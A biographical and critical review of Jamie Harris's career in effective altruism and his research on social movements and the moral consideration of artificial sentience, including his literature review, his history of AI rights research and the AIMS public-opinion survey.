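# Jamie Harris: career and research on the moral consideration of artificial sentience

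## Education, posts and current role

Jamie Harris is a British researcher and programme leader best known for his work on whether people will come to care about the interests of machines. From about 2018 to 2022 he worked at the Sentience Institute, a small American think tank, where he studied past social movements and co-wrote a literature review on the moral inclusion of artificial entities. He also co-founded Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people find work that benefits animals. He now leads online courses at the Centre for Effective Altruism.

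Sentience is the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as pleasure and pain. Artificial entities are machines, software, robots, simulations and AI systems made by humans or other entities. Artificial sentience is sentience in an artificial entity, though Harris also uses the phrase for the sentient entities themselves. Moral consideration means giving weight to an entity's interests in moral judgement, social norms or law. As Harris uses the term, it need not imply that the entity has intrinsic moral value. Moral circle expansion is an increase in the range of beings that receive moral consideration, or in how much they receive. AI welfare is the study and protection of the interests that AI systems may have. Field-building means developing the researchers, institutions, journals and funding that a new subject needs.

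Harris has spent most of his working life in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Many of its members accept longtermism, the view that the value of present actions depends mainly on their effects on the very long-term future. The terms "s-risk" and "transformative AI" also come from the movement. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale in the far future. Transformative AI is AI so broadly capable that its use would drastically change economies, politics and society.

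No source gives dates for all of Harris's posts. Where a start or end date is missing, the table uses the date of the first or last work he signed or presented for the organisation, or of the earliest profile that mentions the post.

| Post | Years | Evidence for the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolteacher | until about 2018 | No source gives a start; he was teaching while he ran the London group |
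| Organiser, Effective Animal Altruism London | January 2017 to at least January 2019 | His own report on the group |
| Researcher and podcast host, Sentience Institute | 2018 or very early 2019 to August 2022 | On the staff by January 2019; the end is his last signed report |
| Co-founder and researcher, Animal Advocacy Careers | July 2019 to 2022 | The end is his last talk for the charity |
| Managing director, Leaf | 2022 to 2024 or 2025 | Still in post in May 2024; president by May 2025 |
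| Program associate, Macroscopic Ventures | ended by May 2025 | No source gives a start, and he signed no forum post for it |
| Fund manager, Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund | by December 2024 to 2026 | The start is his first signed post for the fund |
| Courses Project Lead, Centre for Effective Altruism | by May 2025 to the present | First appears in a profile of May 2025 |

### Teaching, a London group and the Sentience Institute

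Harris has a first-class degree in History from Oxford, according to his Centre for Effective Altruism staff profile, *Jamie Harris*. An older Sentience Institute profile, also titled *Jamie Harris*, lists a Postgraduate Certificate in Education, a teaching qualification, from Nottingham. Teaching was his first full-time job. In his spare time he wrote a research blog and volunteered for animal charities, including The Humane League and the Good Food Institute. From January 2017 he also organised Effective Animal Altruism London, a local group for people who wanted to help animals as effectively as possible.

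He then assessed whether the group had been worth the effort. Harris (2019), in *A case study for animal-focused local EA movement building*, estimated that 320 different people had come to at least one event in 2018. He surveyed the more engaged members, and 28 replied. After discounting for flattering answers and for changes that would have happened anyway, he credited the group with about 1.5 significant career changes over two years. He put the cost at roughly £10,000, nearly all of it a notional value for the organisers' time. That is about £6,400 per career change, compared with the careers charity 80,000 Hours' estimate of £470 for its own work. Harris argued that career changes captured only part of the group's effect, and that animal work was valuable enough to make up the difference. Since he chose whom to survey and set the discounts himself, the estimate is little more than a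 guess, though the result went against his own interest.

The group probably did change Harris's own career. He suspected that he would not have got his job at the Sentience Institute without it.

Jacy Reese Anthis and Kelly Anthis founded the institute in June 2017 to study how societies widen their moral circle. It has always been small, growing from three staff to four in late summer 2018, according to Sentience Institute (2018). That report does not name the recruit, but the timing fits Harris, who called himself an employee the following January. *2020 End of Year Summary* (Anthis, 2020) reports that everyone worked remotely and that spending for 2020 had reached only $85,363 by late November. The institute began with farmed animals, which it considered an important and neglected focus. It added artificial sentience as a second focus in late 2020, according to *2021 End of Year Summary*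 (Ladak, 2021).

Harris wrote case studies of social movements and reviews of research on changing behaviour and opinion, and later studied artificial entities. He also hosted the institute's podcast, which began in December 2019 as a series of interviews with activists, entrepreneurs and researchers about advocacy strategy. His last signed report there, a history of research on AI rights, came out in August 2022.

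Three of Harris's colleagues at the institute contributed to the research on artificial entities. Jacy Reese Anthis, a social scientist who wrote *The End of Animal Farming*, co-authored the 2021 literature review with Harris. Ali Ladak, whose background is in economics and cognitive science, led a study of what happens when people take the perspective of animals and artificial entities. Janet Pauketat, a social psychologist, led a study of which people are most inclined to give AI systems moral consideration. Anthis also co-authored both of those studies, according to his publication list (Anthis 2024). He is now a doctoral candidate at the University of Chicago and a visiting scholar at Stanford.

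### Animal Advocacy Careers

Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains founders and gives them seed money, offered Harris a place on its 2019 incubation programme. He did not take it, but he and Lauren Mee co-founded a charity that came out of the programme, and Mee became chief executive. Harris stayed at the institute during this time, later part-time. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Animal Advocacy Careers* gives the charity's seed funding as $25,000, followed by another $25,000 about a year later.

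The founders believed that animal charities were short of skilled people, especially managers, and that posts stayed open for months as a result. Their evidence at the launch was thin: Animal Advocacy Careers cited a survey and interviews with ten chief executives and hiring staff, plus a short survey of nine conference attendees. The charity therefore spent much of its first year on research. Harris compared the filled jobs at 27 nonprofits with the jobs they were advertising, reasoning that hard-to-fill roles would make up a larger share of the adverts than of the filled jobs. Fundraising, lobbying and operations fitted that pattern, but campaigning did not. Harris called this "weak evidence" in a conference talk, *Maximize your impact for animals*, which seems fair.

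In 2020, Animal Advocacy Careers began offering management training for people already working at animal charities and written guides to particular careers, then added a free online course and one-to-one calls in which Harris gave advice. The charity had two staff at the time, working the equivalent of 1.6 full-time jobs. According to its review of that year, it won $432,000 over two years from the funder Open Philanthropy.

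The course and the calls were also randomised controlled trials, each with a plan registered in advance. Animal Advocacy Careers described them in *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* (September 2021). Half of the applicants were invited to the service they had asked for, and the other half received an apology and served as the control group. The calls lasted about an hour each and drew 134 applicants, of whom 68 were invited and 62 had a call. The course lasted about nine weeks and drew 321 applicants. Of the 161 invited, 120 finished at least a tenth of it and 42 finished all of it.

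Six months after applying, both groups answered questions about their attitudes, their career plans, the career steps they had taken, and how much good they expected to do. The analysis covered everyone invited who gave usable answers, whether or not they had taken up the offer.

On career behaviour, people offered a call scored an average of 1.05 points higher than their control group. This meant that about an additional one in ten people reported a new role that could help animals, and an additional two in ten had changed which nonprofits they supported. They also scored 0.48 points higher on expected impact, roughly equivalent to one participant in four moving up one step on the answer scale. The course's clearest effect was on career plans, at 0.67 points. Neither service changed attitudes much. Each applicant for a call took about 3.5 times as much staff time as each applicant for the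 course, so the charity guessed that the course was slightly better value.

Many people never answered the second survey, and more dropped out of the control groups than out of the groups offered a service. The people who remained in the two groups may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the advice, so the results lose some of the benefit of randomising. The research organisation Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data using other methods and found effects of similar size, but none were statistically significant. An adviser on the study welcomed the trials in a public comment but thought the evidence was too weak to rank the two services.

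Animal Advocacy Careers ranked them anyway, paused the advice calls for a year and put its effort into the course. By 2024, when Harris had moved on to Leaf, the charity was calling the trials a mistake because they had used up staff time, meant turning away half of the applicants and given an "illusion of greater certainty". According to its newer figures, advice calls had been a major influence on seven job placements and the course on five, and the calls had more often led to senior posts.

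That reversal is worded more confidently than the evidence justifies. Seven against five is a tiny difference, and the charity itself judged which influences were major. The better argument against the trials is that careers take years to change, and the main survey came after six months.

### Leaf

Harris still spoke for the charity at a conference in Oxford in 2022, but that year he also took over Leaf from Alex Holness-Tofts. Leaf is a nonprofit that runs programmes for academically gifted teenagers in Britain on how to do good with their lives. Harris had been advising its founder unpaid, and after taking over he ran it almost alone for three years.

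Leaf's first programmes were residential. The 2023 programme drew 755 applicants, up from 174 the year before, and Harris worked with the researcher Michael Noetel to evaluate it. Three months after it ended, they compared the teenagers who had won a place with those who had narrowly missed one, adjusting for differences between the groups. They found some signs of benefit, but these did not seem enough to justify the cost. In Leaf's *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots*, published in May 2024, Harris guessed that the programme had been about a third as cost-effective as its predecessor. He shelved the residential format indefinitely. He had also applied for other jobs in late 2023, when he was pessimistic about Leaf's prospects.

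A set of online courses in early 2024, including one on mathematics and morality and another on the dangers of AI, attracted 1,563 applications. The round cost about £30,000, or £40 for each student who completed any level of it. Most participants in the top tier reported changes to their career plans, but the courses' effect on students' lives is less clear, because these changes were self-reported and there was no comparison group like the one in 2023.

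Jonah Boucher has since become managing director, and Harris is now president of the board. Leaf reported that Boucher's summer 2025 round had 367 students, about twice as many as a year earlier, at half the net cost to funders.

### Grantmaking and the current role

Harris has also worked in grantmaking. He was a program associate at Macroscopic Ventures, which makes grants to reduce s-risks. The job grew partly out of an optional project he did during an introductory fellowship on s-risks at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. He was also a fund manager for a few hours a week at the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which funds projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement.

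Harris has almost certainly left that second post. The newest version of his profile lists it as a past job, and in spring 2026 Harris, by then the fund's only manager, was advertising for a full-time head to take it over. An older version of the profile, which accompanies his list of forum posts up to May 2026, still describes him as a fund manager with "very light-touch involvement".

Harris's main job is Courses Project Lead at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the central organisations in the effective altruism movement. He leads a team that runs online programmes for people who want to use their careers to help others, including a career bootcamp that attracts a fair number of experienced professionals. Much of what he has published since August 2025 is about AI.

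In July 2025 Harris described how he had got what he considered his seven proper paid roles. Two, as a teacher and at the Sentience Institute, came directly through an open hiring round. Two more, at Animal Advocacy Careers and the Centre for Effective Altruism, came through a variation on an open round, and his job at the Centre differed from the one advertised. The other three, at Leaf, Macroscopic Ventures and the Infrastructure Fund, had no public round. The Centre and the body that houses the Infrastructure Fund had both rejected him in open rounds before he worked there.

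Harris tentatively concluded that unpaid work in a field leads to other opportunities and that organisations often have needs they never advertise. His own career broadly fits this, though it is only one case. He noted that his privileged upbringing, good school, supportive parents and first-class Oxford degree helped him get his first job and probably some of the later ones.

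## The path from animal advocacy to artificial sentience

Animal advocates often compare their cause with earlier ones, such as the campaign against slavery. In his first years at the Sentience Institute, Harris investigated whether advocates can learn anything from such comparisons, and whether small groups ever change history on purpose. He later drew on this work when he argued that artificial sentience also deserved attention.

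### Can a small group change history?

In *How Tractable is Changing the Course of History?* (2019), Harris asked how far a few thoughtful people, such as the staff of one animal charity, can change history in the way they intend. Anthis edited the study, and Harris later cited it as their joint work.

Such people could fail to make a difference for several reasons. If economic growth widens the moral circle by itself, advocates add little. The outcome might also depend on luck, or on a private decision that outsiders cannot influence, such as one a politician makes while talking with a single adviser. Harris called luck and hard-to-influence decisions "contingency". Advocates need the course of history to be changeable, but still predictable enough that they can anticipate the effects of their work.

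Harris examined historians' arguments about the causes of the industrial revolution, the French Revolution, the First World War and American environmentalism, mostly using summaries and literature reviews. The war looked the most contingent. The historian A. J. P. Taylor pointed out that five of the six men posted to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand did nothing, and that the sixth got his shot only because the procession changed its route. In France, debt and a broken tax system made some radical change hard to avoid, though the Revolution could have taken many paths. The most encouraging case for advocates was *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book about pesticides. Animal Charity Evaluators had estimated that Carson brought forward the American environmental movement by one to ten years, though Harris thought ten was too many.

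Sociologists have also counted how often movements get what they want. William Gamson studied 53 American groups that challenged the status quo between 1800 and 1945. About 49% won new advantages for the people they meant to help, and 42% won neither advantages nor acceptance. Katrin Uba's later review found that about half of 244 movement organisations and parties had a direct effect on policy. Paul Burstein and April Linton found a clearly substantial effect for only 31% of the movement organisations and interest groups in their review. Harris noted that Gamson's rate is probably too high for groups in general, because scholars rarely study groups too small to leave a trace. Other studies suggested that movements seldom succeed without public support or political allies.

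Harris concluded that small groups can significantly influence history, and that longtermists should therefore make moral circle expansion a high priority. He became less hopeful during the work because he came to see contingency as more important than he had thought. Anthis became slightly more optimistic.

The argument is weakest in moving from winning a concession to changing the long-term future. Nearly half of Gamson's groups won something, but that is little evidence of how many of those gains still mattered a century later. Harris acknowledged that many new laws will not greatly affect humanity's trajectory. Closer to his later subject, he also suggested that the breadth of the moral circle might come to depend on a few people with influence over technologies such as superintelligence, who may be easier to persuade than a whole society.

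### Lessons from Fair Trade and other movements

Two months later, in *What Can the Farmed Animal Movement Learn from History?*, Harris (2019) argued that a single historical example deserves very little weight on its own. A movement's outcome has many possible causes, and people who know the outcome tend to think they would have predicted it. Patterns that recur across several movements are better evidence, so Harris wanted the institute to look for those rather than try to settle what caused any one success.

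By June 2021 the institute had published five case studies: British antislavery, international Fair Trade, and the American movements against abortion, against the death penalty and for prisoners' rights. The Fair Trade movement, the subject of Harris's April 2021 study, is perhaps the closest parallel to vegan campaigning. It certifies goods, such as coffee, whose producers in poorer countries get better terms, and asks shoppers to choose them.

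Fair Trade marketing made more people aware of the movement, but shoppers' habits changed little, and certified goods remain a small share of world trade. Certification standards seem to have dropped when campaigners worked with mainstream companies. Campaigners also did little about tariffs and trade rules, which Harris considered arguably the root of the problem. On the positive side, people who take part in ethical consumer campaigns are more likely to take part in other activism, and some Fair Trade shoppers would probably never have donated to the world's poorest people.

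This fitted Harris's view that animal charities put too much effort into persuading individuals. In 2016, the largest American farmed animal groups spent 46% of their resources on public opinion and personal diets, and only 7% on policy and law. But Fair Trade alone is not enough evidence for that criticism. Higher prices could explain the low sales just as well as the choice of tactics, and ethical shopping and activism may be linked only because the same sort of person does both.

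In *Key Lessons From Social Movement History* (2021), Harris combined the institute's case studies with other researchers' studies of children's rights, environmentalism, climate change and antislavery. He scored each movement's success by its effects on institutions, individual behaviour and public opinion, and by whether the institutions it targeted had accepted it. He also scored strategic choices, such as how confrontational the movement was, and tactics, based on his rough impression of how it had divided its resources. He then looked for correlations among the 43 metrics. Movements that put more resources into education and changing attitudes tended to do better, and those that put more into corporate campaigns tended to do worse. In a footnote, Harris admitted that the corporate result was weak evidence against the institute's own preference for changing institutions, since corporate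 campaigns are a common way to do that.

These correlations deserve almost no weight. Harris compared few movements and assigned the scores himself. The 43 metrics make 903 possible pairs, and though he did not test them all, about one in twenty tests between unrelated scores will look significant by chance. A commenter, MichaelStJules, asked whether he had corrected for this. Harris replied that he had not, because the analysis was exploratory, and that the institute had discussed at length whether to use it at all. MichaelStJules then pointed out that a correction would very likely leave no significant results.

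His comparisons of how campaigns unfolded are more useful. Members of Parliament led the British Abolition Committee, which sought mass support only after it had gained political standing, and Britain was among the first countries to ban the slave trade. The American Anti-Slavery Society had less professional leaders and began with mass messaging. Its membership grew fast, but American campaigners won no victories for slaves until they changed their approach. The recent push to suspend executions in the United States was fairly successful, and European political institutions, the American Bar Association and Supreme Court justices drove it before grassroots groups joined. Early twentieth-century campaigners against execution had started with the grassroots, and the later court strategy won only a temporary victory.

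Harris concluded that movements for future sentient beings should first build a credible, professional base. He thought they could add public campaigns, consumer action and pressure on companies later, where those tactics made sense. The contrast between British and American antislavery efforts offers some support for this view, but slavery was far more entrenched in American politics than in British politics, so a more professional American antislavery society might have failed just as badly.

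### The argument of February 2021

Harris had already recommended much the same order for artificial sentience four months earlier. Harris (2021), in *The Importance of Artificial Sentience*, did not number the steps of his argument, but they come to roughly this:

1. Artificial sentience is possible.
2. Artificial sentient beings could exist in vast numbers.
3. Many of them could suffer.
4. People who act early could have unusual influence over how society treats them.

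To argue that artificial sentience is possible, Harris borrowed a thought experiment from Anthis. Doctors treat a patient with a disease like Alzheimer's by replacing damaged neurons with computer chips that do exactly the same job. After the first few thousand replacements, the patient feels no different. The doctors continue until no biological neurons remain, and the patient still feels, thinks and acts as before. The patient's brain is now entirely artificial, yet the patient seems to be as sentient as ever.

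The story assumes that you still feel as you did before, which a sceptic would deny. The philosopher John Searle described a similar case in which a person's experience shrinks away while their behaviour continues. David Chalmers argued that this is implausible, because someone whose experience was fading would have to remain sincerely convinced that it was not. Chalmers's argument is good, but it covers only a faithful working copy of a human brain, so it does not show that a chatbot or a warehouse robot could feel anything.

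Harris also searched Google Scholar and found 22 publications that commented on whether artificial sentience is possible or will occur. Twelve concluded that it probably is possible or will occur, one concluded the opposite, and nine were mixed or unclear. The sample is small, and people who think machine consciousness is impossible may be less inclined to write about it, but it is enough to show that Harris was not relying on a fringe belief.

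The number of artificial entities could be enormous because software is easy to copy. Harris had in mind software emulations of whole brains, and simulations and subroutines (smaller programs that run inside larger ones) within a superintelligent AI. He thought there might be many trillions of human-equivalent lives on Earth alone, and more if humanity colonised space or made simpler minds that needed less energy. Even if only a small proportion of these entities were sentient, their welfare would matter a great deal.

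It is harder to say whether artificial minds would suffer. Harris accepted that future technology might abolish suffering, and that some writers consider happy futures more likely than terrible ones. But humans have enslaved one another, built factory farms and mostly ignored the suffering of wild animals, and they might treat useful machines no better. People might feel some sympathy for a humanoid robot, but they would feel none for a subroutine with no face or body. Harris also worried about "substratism", an unjustified disregard for minds that run on silicon rather than biological cells. Artificial minds might also suffer without cruelty or prejudice if they evolved under competitive pressures like those that make wild animals' lives so hard.

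The comparison with factory farming is limited because farmers use animals that can already suffer, whereas engineers might be able to build machines that do the same work without feeling anything. Harris's reasons therefore make widespread suffering a serious possibility, but they do not show that it is likely.

Harris argued that early action could have unusual leverage, citing growing academic interest and a series of official gestures. A 2006 paper for a British government office suggested that robots might have rights within 20 to 50 years. In 2010 a Japanese mayor gave a household registry entry to Paro, a care robot shaped like a baby seal. Saudi Arabia made a robot called Sophia a citizen in 2017. That year the European Parliament also voted by 396 to 123 for a resolution suggesting a future legal status for robots, but the European Commission left the idea out of its strategy after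 experts protested.

Most of this is poor evidence of concern for machines. Harris thought Sophia's citizenship was probably publicity for a technology summit. The Parliament's proposal would have made sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused, which has little to do with their welfare.

The better argument for leverage is that almost nobody was doing this work. People for the Ethical Treatment of Reinforcement Learners, which holds that machine minds have moral weight, seemed to have posted nothing since 2015. The founder of the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots described its website as "humorous" but based on an idea that might one day become relevant. One competent organisation could matter a great deal in such a neglected field, provided that wider interest followed. It could matter even more if AI soon "locked in" society's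 values, making them hard to change.

### Research and field-building before mass outreach

Early advocates may have unusual influence, which means they can also do a lot of damage. Harris thought that the subject was easy to dismiss because it was technical and futuristic, and that a clumsy public campaign might hurt its reputation before serious work had begun. He also worried about the "unilateralist's curse". When many people can each act alone, the most optimistic of them is likely to act even if most of the others think it is a mistake.

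It was also unclear what campaigners would demand. Animal advocates can ask a supermarket to stop selling eggs from caged hens, but there was no obvious equivalent for artificial sentience. Harris therefore proposed to begin with research into people's attitudes and possible policies. He also wanted advocates to approach researchers in related fields and people already working for other neglected groups, such as animals and future generations. These people were unlikely to organise against the idea. Approaching them would also test it with little effort, since a mass campaign would have little hope if the most receptive audience showed no interest.

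Harris modelled the new field on global priorities research, which compares the world's problems, and welfare biology, which studies wild animals' wellbeing. Both offered precedents for a programme of books, journal articles, conferences, grants and new institutes. Harris also carried over the practice of winning elite support early, citing British antislavery campaigners' careful approaches to MPs and judges. He took a warning about partial reforms from the debates over animal and prisoners' rights. Lawsuits over conditions in American prisons may have encouraged the building of more prisons, and a modest rule about machines could similarly backfire.

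The plan also suited Harris's employer, the Sentience Institute, which did the kind of work he was recommending, though that does not make the plan wrong. He wrote that funding relevant research was perhaps the most urgent way to help, and that lack of money was the institute's main constraint.

### What the case depends on

In October 2021, Harris published *Prioritization Questions for Artificial Sentience*, a chain of questions whose answers could overturn the case for prioritizing artificial sentience. He asked whether to accept longtermism, then whether longtermists should focus on s-risks, then whether they should focus on moral circle expansion, and finally whether artificial sentience was the right part of the moral circle to work on. He mostly left the questions open, and thought people should answer them with probabilities rather than a plain yes or no.

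Suppose a donor is deciding whether to fund advocacy for artificial sentience. She accepts longtermism because she thinks future lives matter as much as present ones and people today can reliably affect them. She also thinks preventing terrible suffering is the most important thing to do for the future. She then considers moral circle expansion and asks whether changes in values last. If she concludes that attitudes usually drift back within a generation, she will expect a successful campaign in the 2020s to do little for minds created in the 2200s.

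The suffering of those minds is no less important after her "no," but she should look for another way to prevent it, such as work on how powerful AI systems might avoid destructive conflict. Baumann discussed a similar choice in *Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering on moral circle expansion* (2021), a Sentience Institute podcast interview that Harris hosted. He called concern for excluded beings a plausible priority, but named broad efforts to improve the future as another.

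If the donor does not give special weight to suffering, wider moral concern may still help, because a society that ignores some sentient beings will probably use its resources badly even if those beings are happy. But Harris doubted that this benefit alone would make moral circle expansion competitive with other longtermist work. If the donor rejects longtermism, artificial sentience may not be a priority for her for now, since most artificial sentient beings would presumably live in the very distant future.

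Harris allowed an exception in a footnote. If large numbers of artificial sentient beings will exist soon, people who care mainly about the near future may have reason to help them, much as they have reason to help farmed animals. This argument is simpler than the main one because it doesn't depend on predicting how values will change over centuries, but it makes the large assumption that sentient machines will arrive soon.

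A donor who reaches the end of the chain still has to consider scale, neglectedness and solvability. On scale, Harris asked how many artificial beings would be sentient, whether they would suffer in practice, and whether advocacy might polarise AI researchers or slow work on AI safety. Neglectedness depends partly on whether a movement would arise without help from effective altruists, and on whether discussion of "robot rights" would ever extend to suffering subroutines. For solvability, advocates need something useful to ask for and enough money to campaign for it. Harris compared the likely cost of a mature movement with nonprofit spending on Fair Trade (probably not much above $100 million a year) and on farmed animals (about $165 million).

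Someone who was 70% sure of each of the four main steps in this chain would be only 24% sure of them all, if the steps are independent. The case could still hold because the possible benefits are so large, but the donor has to be comfortable backing a long shot. Harris's list of questions also includes whether the donor is comfortable with that.

Harris also raised a possibility more troubling than wasted money, which is that if powerful agents come to care about artificial minds, an enemy could blackmail them by threatening to torture those minds. Wider compassion might make such threats more effective, but it might also make them rarer if every powerful agent shared it. He did not claim to know which effect would be stronger.

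### Distraction, animals first and misplaced concern

The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane and the design researcher Jelle van Dijk argued in 2020 that the debate about robot rights distracts from biased algorithms, the loss of privacy and the exploitation of workers behind AI systems, which harm the least privileged people most. They also argued that robots are not the kind of thing that can have rights.

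In his February essay, Harris mentioned the complaint that such work has little relevance to present-day concerns, but replied only that academic interest was growing. This does not answer the complaint, since academics can be interested in the wrong thing. He gave a better answer to a reader who worried that the work would compete with efforts to prevent human extinction, saying that outreach to new academic audiences might increase the total resources available. The same could be true of present-day concerns, though time and journal space are still limited. In any case, very few people worked on artificial sentience in 2021, so moving them all to other problems would have done little for the victims of biased algorithms. The deeper disagreement is about whether machines could ever be sentient, because if they could not, even a small effort would be wasted.

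One reader commented under the October list that artificial sentience would face serious barriers until animals had moral acceptance and real legal protection. This is a natural worry for an animal advocate, since most societies still permit factory farming even though pigs and chickens are much more obviously sentient than any machine. Harris's historical work partly answers it. He found that laws can change without public support and that policymakers' attitudes matter more to the outcome. Research and field-building also need far fewer supporters than a law does. And if AI might lock in society's values, advocates who wait until animals are protected could act too late. But Harris had no firm evidence on whether concern for one kind of being spreads to others, and listed this as an open question. If it does spread, animal advocacy may be one of the best ways to help artificial minds.

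Another reader cited the philosopher Magnus Vinding's argument that people who care about a being may not want what is best for it. Future people might value the freedom of wild animals, or their right to life, more than how their lives feel. With the best intentions, they might create detailed simulations of the Amazon rainforest in which simulated animals starve and get eaten alive. They might also set a very low standard for what counts as a good life.

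Advocates could respond by promoting concern for what artificial beings experience, rather than a general idea of rights or respect. Harris had noted that the effects of spreading values may depend on which values people spread, so his approach allows for this. It would still be hard to do well because, unlike slaves and prisoners, who could tell their allies what they wanted, a suffering subroutine might have no way to communicate.

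## Studies of what scholars and the public think

Harris wanted to persuade researchers first, but in 2020 no one had systematically counted how many already took the moral consideration of machines seriously, and there was little evidence about public opinion. Harris worked on four studies that tried to fill these gaps.

### A review of 294 publications

*The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (Harris and Anthis, 2021) is a literature review published in *Science and Engineering Ethics*, with Harris as first author. In August and September 2020, Harris and Anthis searched four academic databases and Google Scholar for phrases such as "robot rights", "moral patient" (a being that others can wrong) and "suffering subroutines". They screened 2,692 results, including duplicates, and kept 294 articles, books and conference papers. They left out blog posts, newspaper columns and works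 that only asked whether machines can be responsible for their actions.

Harris and Anthis scored each author's position from 1, a forceful argument against moral consideration, to 5, a forceful argument for it. The 192 scored items averaged 3.8, which they took as widespread agreement that at least some artificial entities could warrant moral consideration in the future.

The search probably produced some of that agreement. Harris and Anthis pointed out that a roboticist who thinks robot rights are too silly to mention would never use the search terms. They even missed "Robots Should Be Slaves", a much-cited 2010 article by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, because she used different vocabulary. They also noted a possible bias in the other direction, since people who find the subject absurd may be keener to write against it. But most academics don't write papers about things they consider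 a waste of time, so the first bias is probably larger.

Computer scientists and computer engineers averaged 2.6, just below the middle of the scale. They were lead authors on only 30 of the 294 items, but theirs is the profession that would build the machines. Harris and Anthis suggested that technical researchers may have other priorities. That might explain why they write so little on the subject, but not why those who do write about it are less favourable.

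The scores also combine very different reasons for moral consideration. Some authors want to protect robots because people who abuse them may become crueller to one another, and they could score highly even if they believe no machine will ever feel anything. An average of 3.8 therefore shows that scholars who write about the subject are mostly open to some kind of moral consideration, but not that scholars in general agree.

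Authors most often named sentience or consciousness as the basis for moral consideration, though others proposed autonomy, rationality or virtue. Thirty-six items drew mainly on one of the major traditions of moral philosophy, which judge actions by their consequences, by duties and rights, or by the character they express, and 34 relied mainly on legal precedent.

Another 23 items used a "social-relational" approach, which the communications scholar David Gunkel and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh developed. On this view, an entity's moral standing depends on how people relate to it and how it appears to them, rather than on its internal workings. A robot dog that a family loves might deserve consideration whether or not it can feel. This avoids having to detect consciousness in a machine, but it offers little to the entities Harris worried about most, such as subroutines, because people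 don't form relationships with them.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi's "information ethics" goes much further. Floridi argued that everything can be understood as information, and that every informational object has some intrinsic moral value. That would include both subroutines and spreadsheets, so applying the framework is mostly a matter of deciding how much each thing counts. Only five items mainly used this framework, but they received 17% of all citations, excluding those to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's hugely cited book *Superintelligence*.

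Writing about the suffering of artificial minds was largely separate from the rest. Searches for terms such as "suffering subroutines" found 25 items, only three of which also appeared in searches for "rights" or "moral" terms. Excluding Bostrom's book, the suffering items averaged eight citations each, compared with 20 for the "rights" items and 24 for the "moral" items. Many came from the Center on Long-Term Risk and other researchers in effective altruism. The small overlap is partly due to differences in jargon, but the low citation counts suggest that few other academics were reading this work.

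Harris and Anthis also reported that academic interest was "growing exponentially", based on a graph of the cumulative total of publications, which can never go down. Such a total can curve upwards much as exponential growth does even when yearly output rises by a constant amount. If scholars publish two papers in the first year, four in the second, six in the third, and so on, the running total is 2, 6, 12, 20, 30, but yearly output rises by only two papers each year and its percentage growth shrinks. Interest in the subject clearly grew, but only yearly counts would show whether it grew exponentially.

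### Where the ideas came from

Harris (2022), the sole author of *The History of AI Rights Research*, used the review as the starting point for a history of the field. He found earlier work through reference lists and later work through citations, and sorted what he found into eleven strands. Science fiction and the philosophy of artificial minds came early. Environmental and animal ethics then challenged the idea that only humans count, and from around 1980 lawyers and futurists began asking whether computers could have legal rights. The other strands are transhumanism (together with effective altruism and longtermism), information ethics, machine ethics, the study of how people interact with computers and robots, social-relational ethics, and moral psychology.

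Harris also searched the full texts of 270 of the review's 294 items for keywords. "Animals" appeared in 80% of them, "conscious" in 65% and "science fiction" in 37%. He did not check the matches by hand, and he warned that "environment", which appeared in 63%, would often mean a robot's surroundings. The 80% figure also includes passing mentions of animals, so the 33% figure for "animal rights" is probably a better guide to how many authors drew on the animal movement. Only 3% mentioned Brian Tomasik, whose essays inspired much of the writing on artificial suffering, so that writing does seem to have been isolated.

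Researchers often seemed unaware of one another's work. In 1992 the law professor Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could become a legal person, without citing any of six earlier works on similar questions. In 2005 and 2006, two teams separately repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants follow orders to give someone electric shocks. One team used a robot as the victim and the other a virtual human. The later paper did not cite the earlier one.

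An author may know a work without citing it, since scholars have an incentive to make their ideas look new. Coeckelbergh and Johnny Søraker both proposed relational theories while in the same department at the University of Twente, and neither cited the other. Harris thought at least one had probably influenced the other.

Harris considered several reasons for the growing interest. Early authors may have made the subject respectable, and robots and AI were becoming more common. The spread of robots and AI is a weak explanation, though, because computing power had been growing exponentially for decades before publications took off. News stories, such as those about the robot Sophia's citizenship, are an even weaker explanation, because the growth seems to have begun before 2006, the date of the earliest story that several authors mention.

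Academic publishing as a whole was also growing exponentially, which seems the most likely explanation for much of the subject's growth. Harris took this possibility seriously, but he did not report whether papers on AI rights became a larger share of all papers, which would be the obvious test.

He ended with four levers for increasing interest further:

- **Copying successful authors.** Some, like Bostrom and Solum, wrote little on the subject but tied it to debates that many people already followed. Others, like Gunkel and Floridi, kept coming back to it for years.
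- **Working with neighbouring fields.** Researchers could attend other fields' conferences and connect machines' interests to human concerns.
- **Building institutions.** The field had almost no journals, conferences or research centres of its own.
- **Writing about legal rights.** Legal articles seemed to attract more citations and to be more useful to policymakers.

The case for new institutions is plausible, but it rests more on studies of other fields than on this history. The evidence for the legal approach is weak, because two of the well-cited legal articles Harris named, from 1981 and 1988, were also among his examples of early work that received little attention for years. Copying successful authors is risky because the history includes little about people who did the same things and failed. Harris acknowledged that there may be such people, and said readers should treat his explanations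 as one interpretation of the evidence.

### The AIMS survey

The literature review found only five papers with surveys on whether artificial entities might deserve moral consideration in the future. Agreement ranged from 9.4% to 70%, with the highest figure coming from an atypical group, members of the World Transhumanist Association.

The Sentience Institute therefore ran its own Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey in November and December 2021, with 1,232 American adults chosen to match the national population. Harris helped design it, but Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis collected and analysed the data.

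In the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022), 75% of people with an opinion agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, but only 48% agreed that they deserve to be included in the moral circle. In the published dataset, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) 2021* (Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues, 2022), 18% thought sentient AI already existed.

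Before the survey, the team registered a range for each of 77 results, with 80% confidence that the result would fall inside it. If that confidence had been justified, about 62 results would have fallen inside their ranges, but only 53 did. Most of the misses were underestimates, and overall the public showed more concern for sentient AIs than the team had expected.
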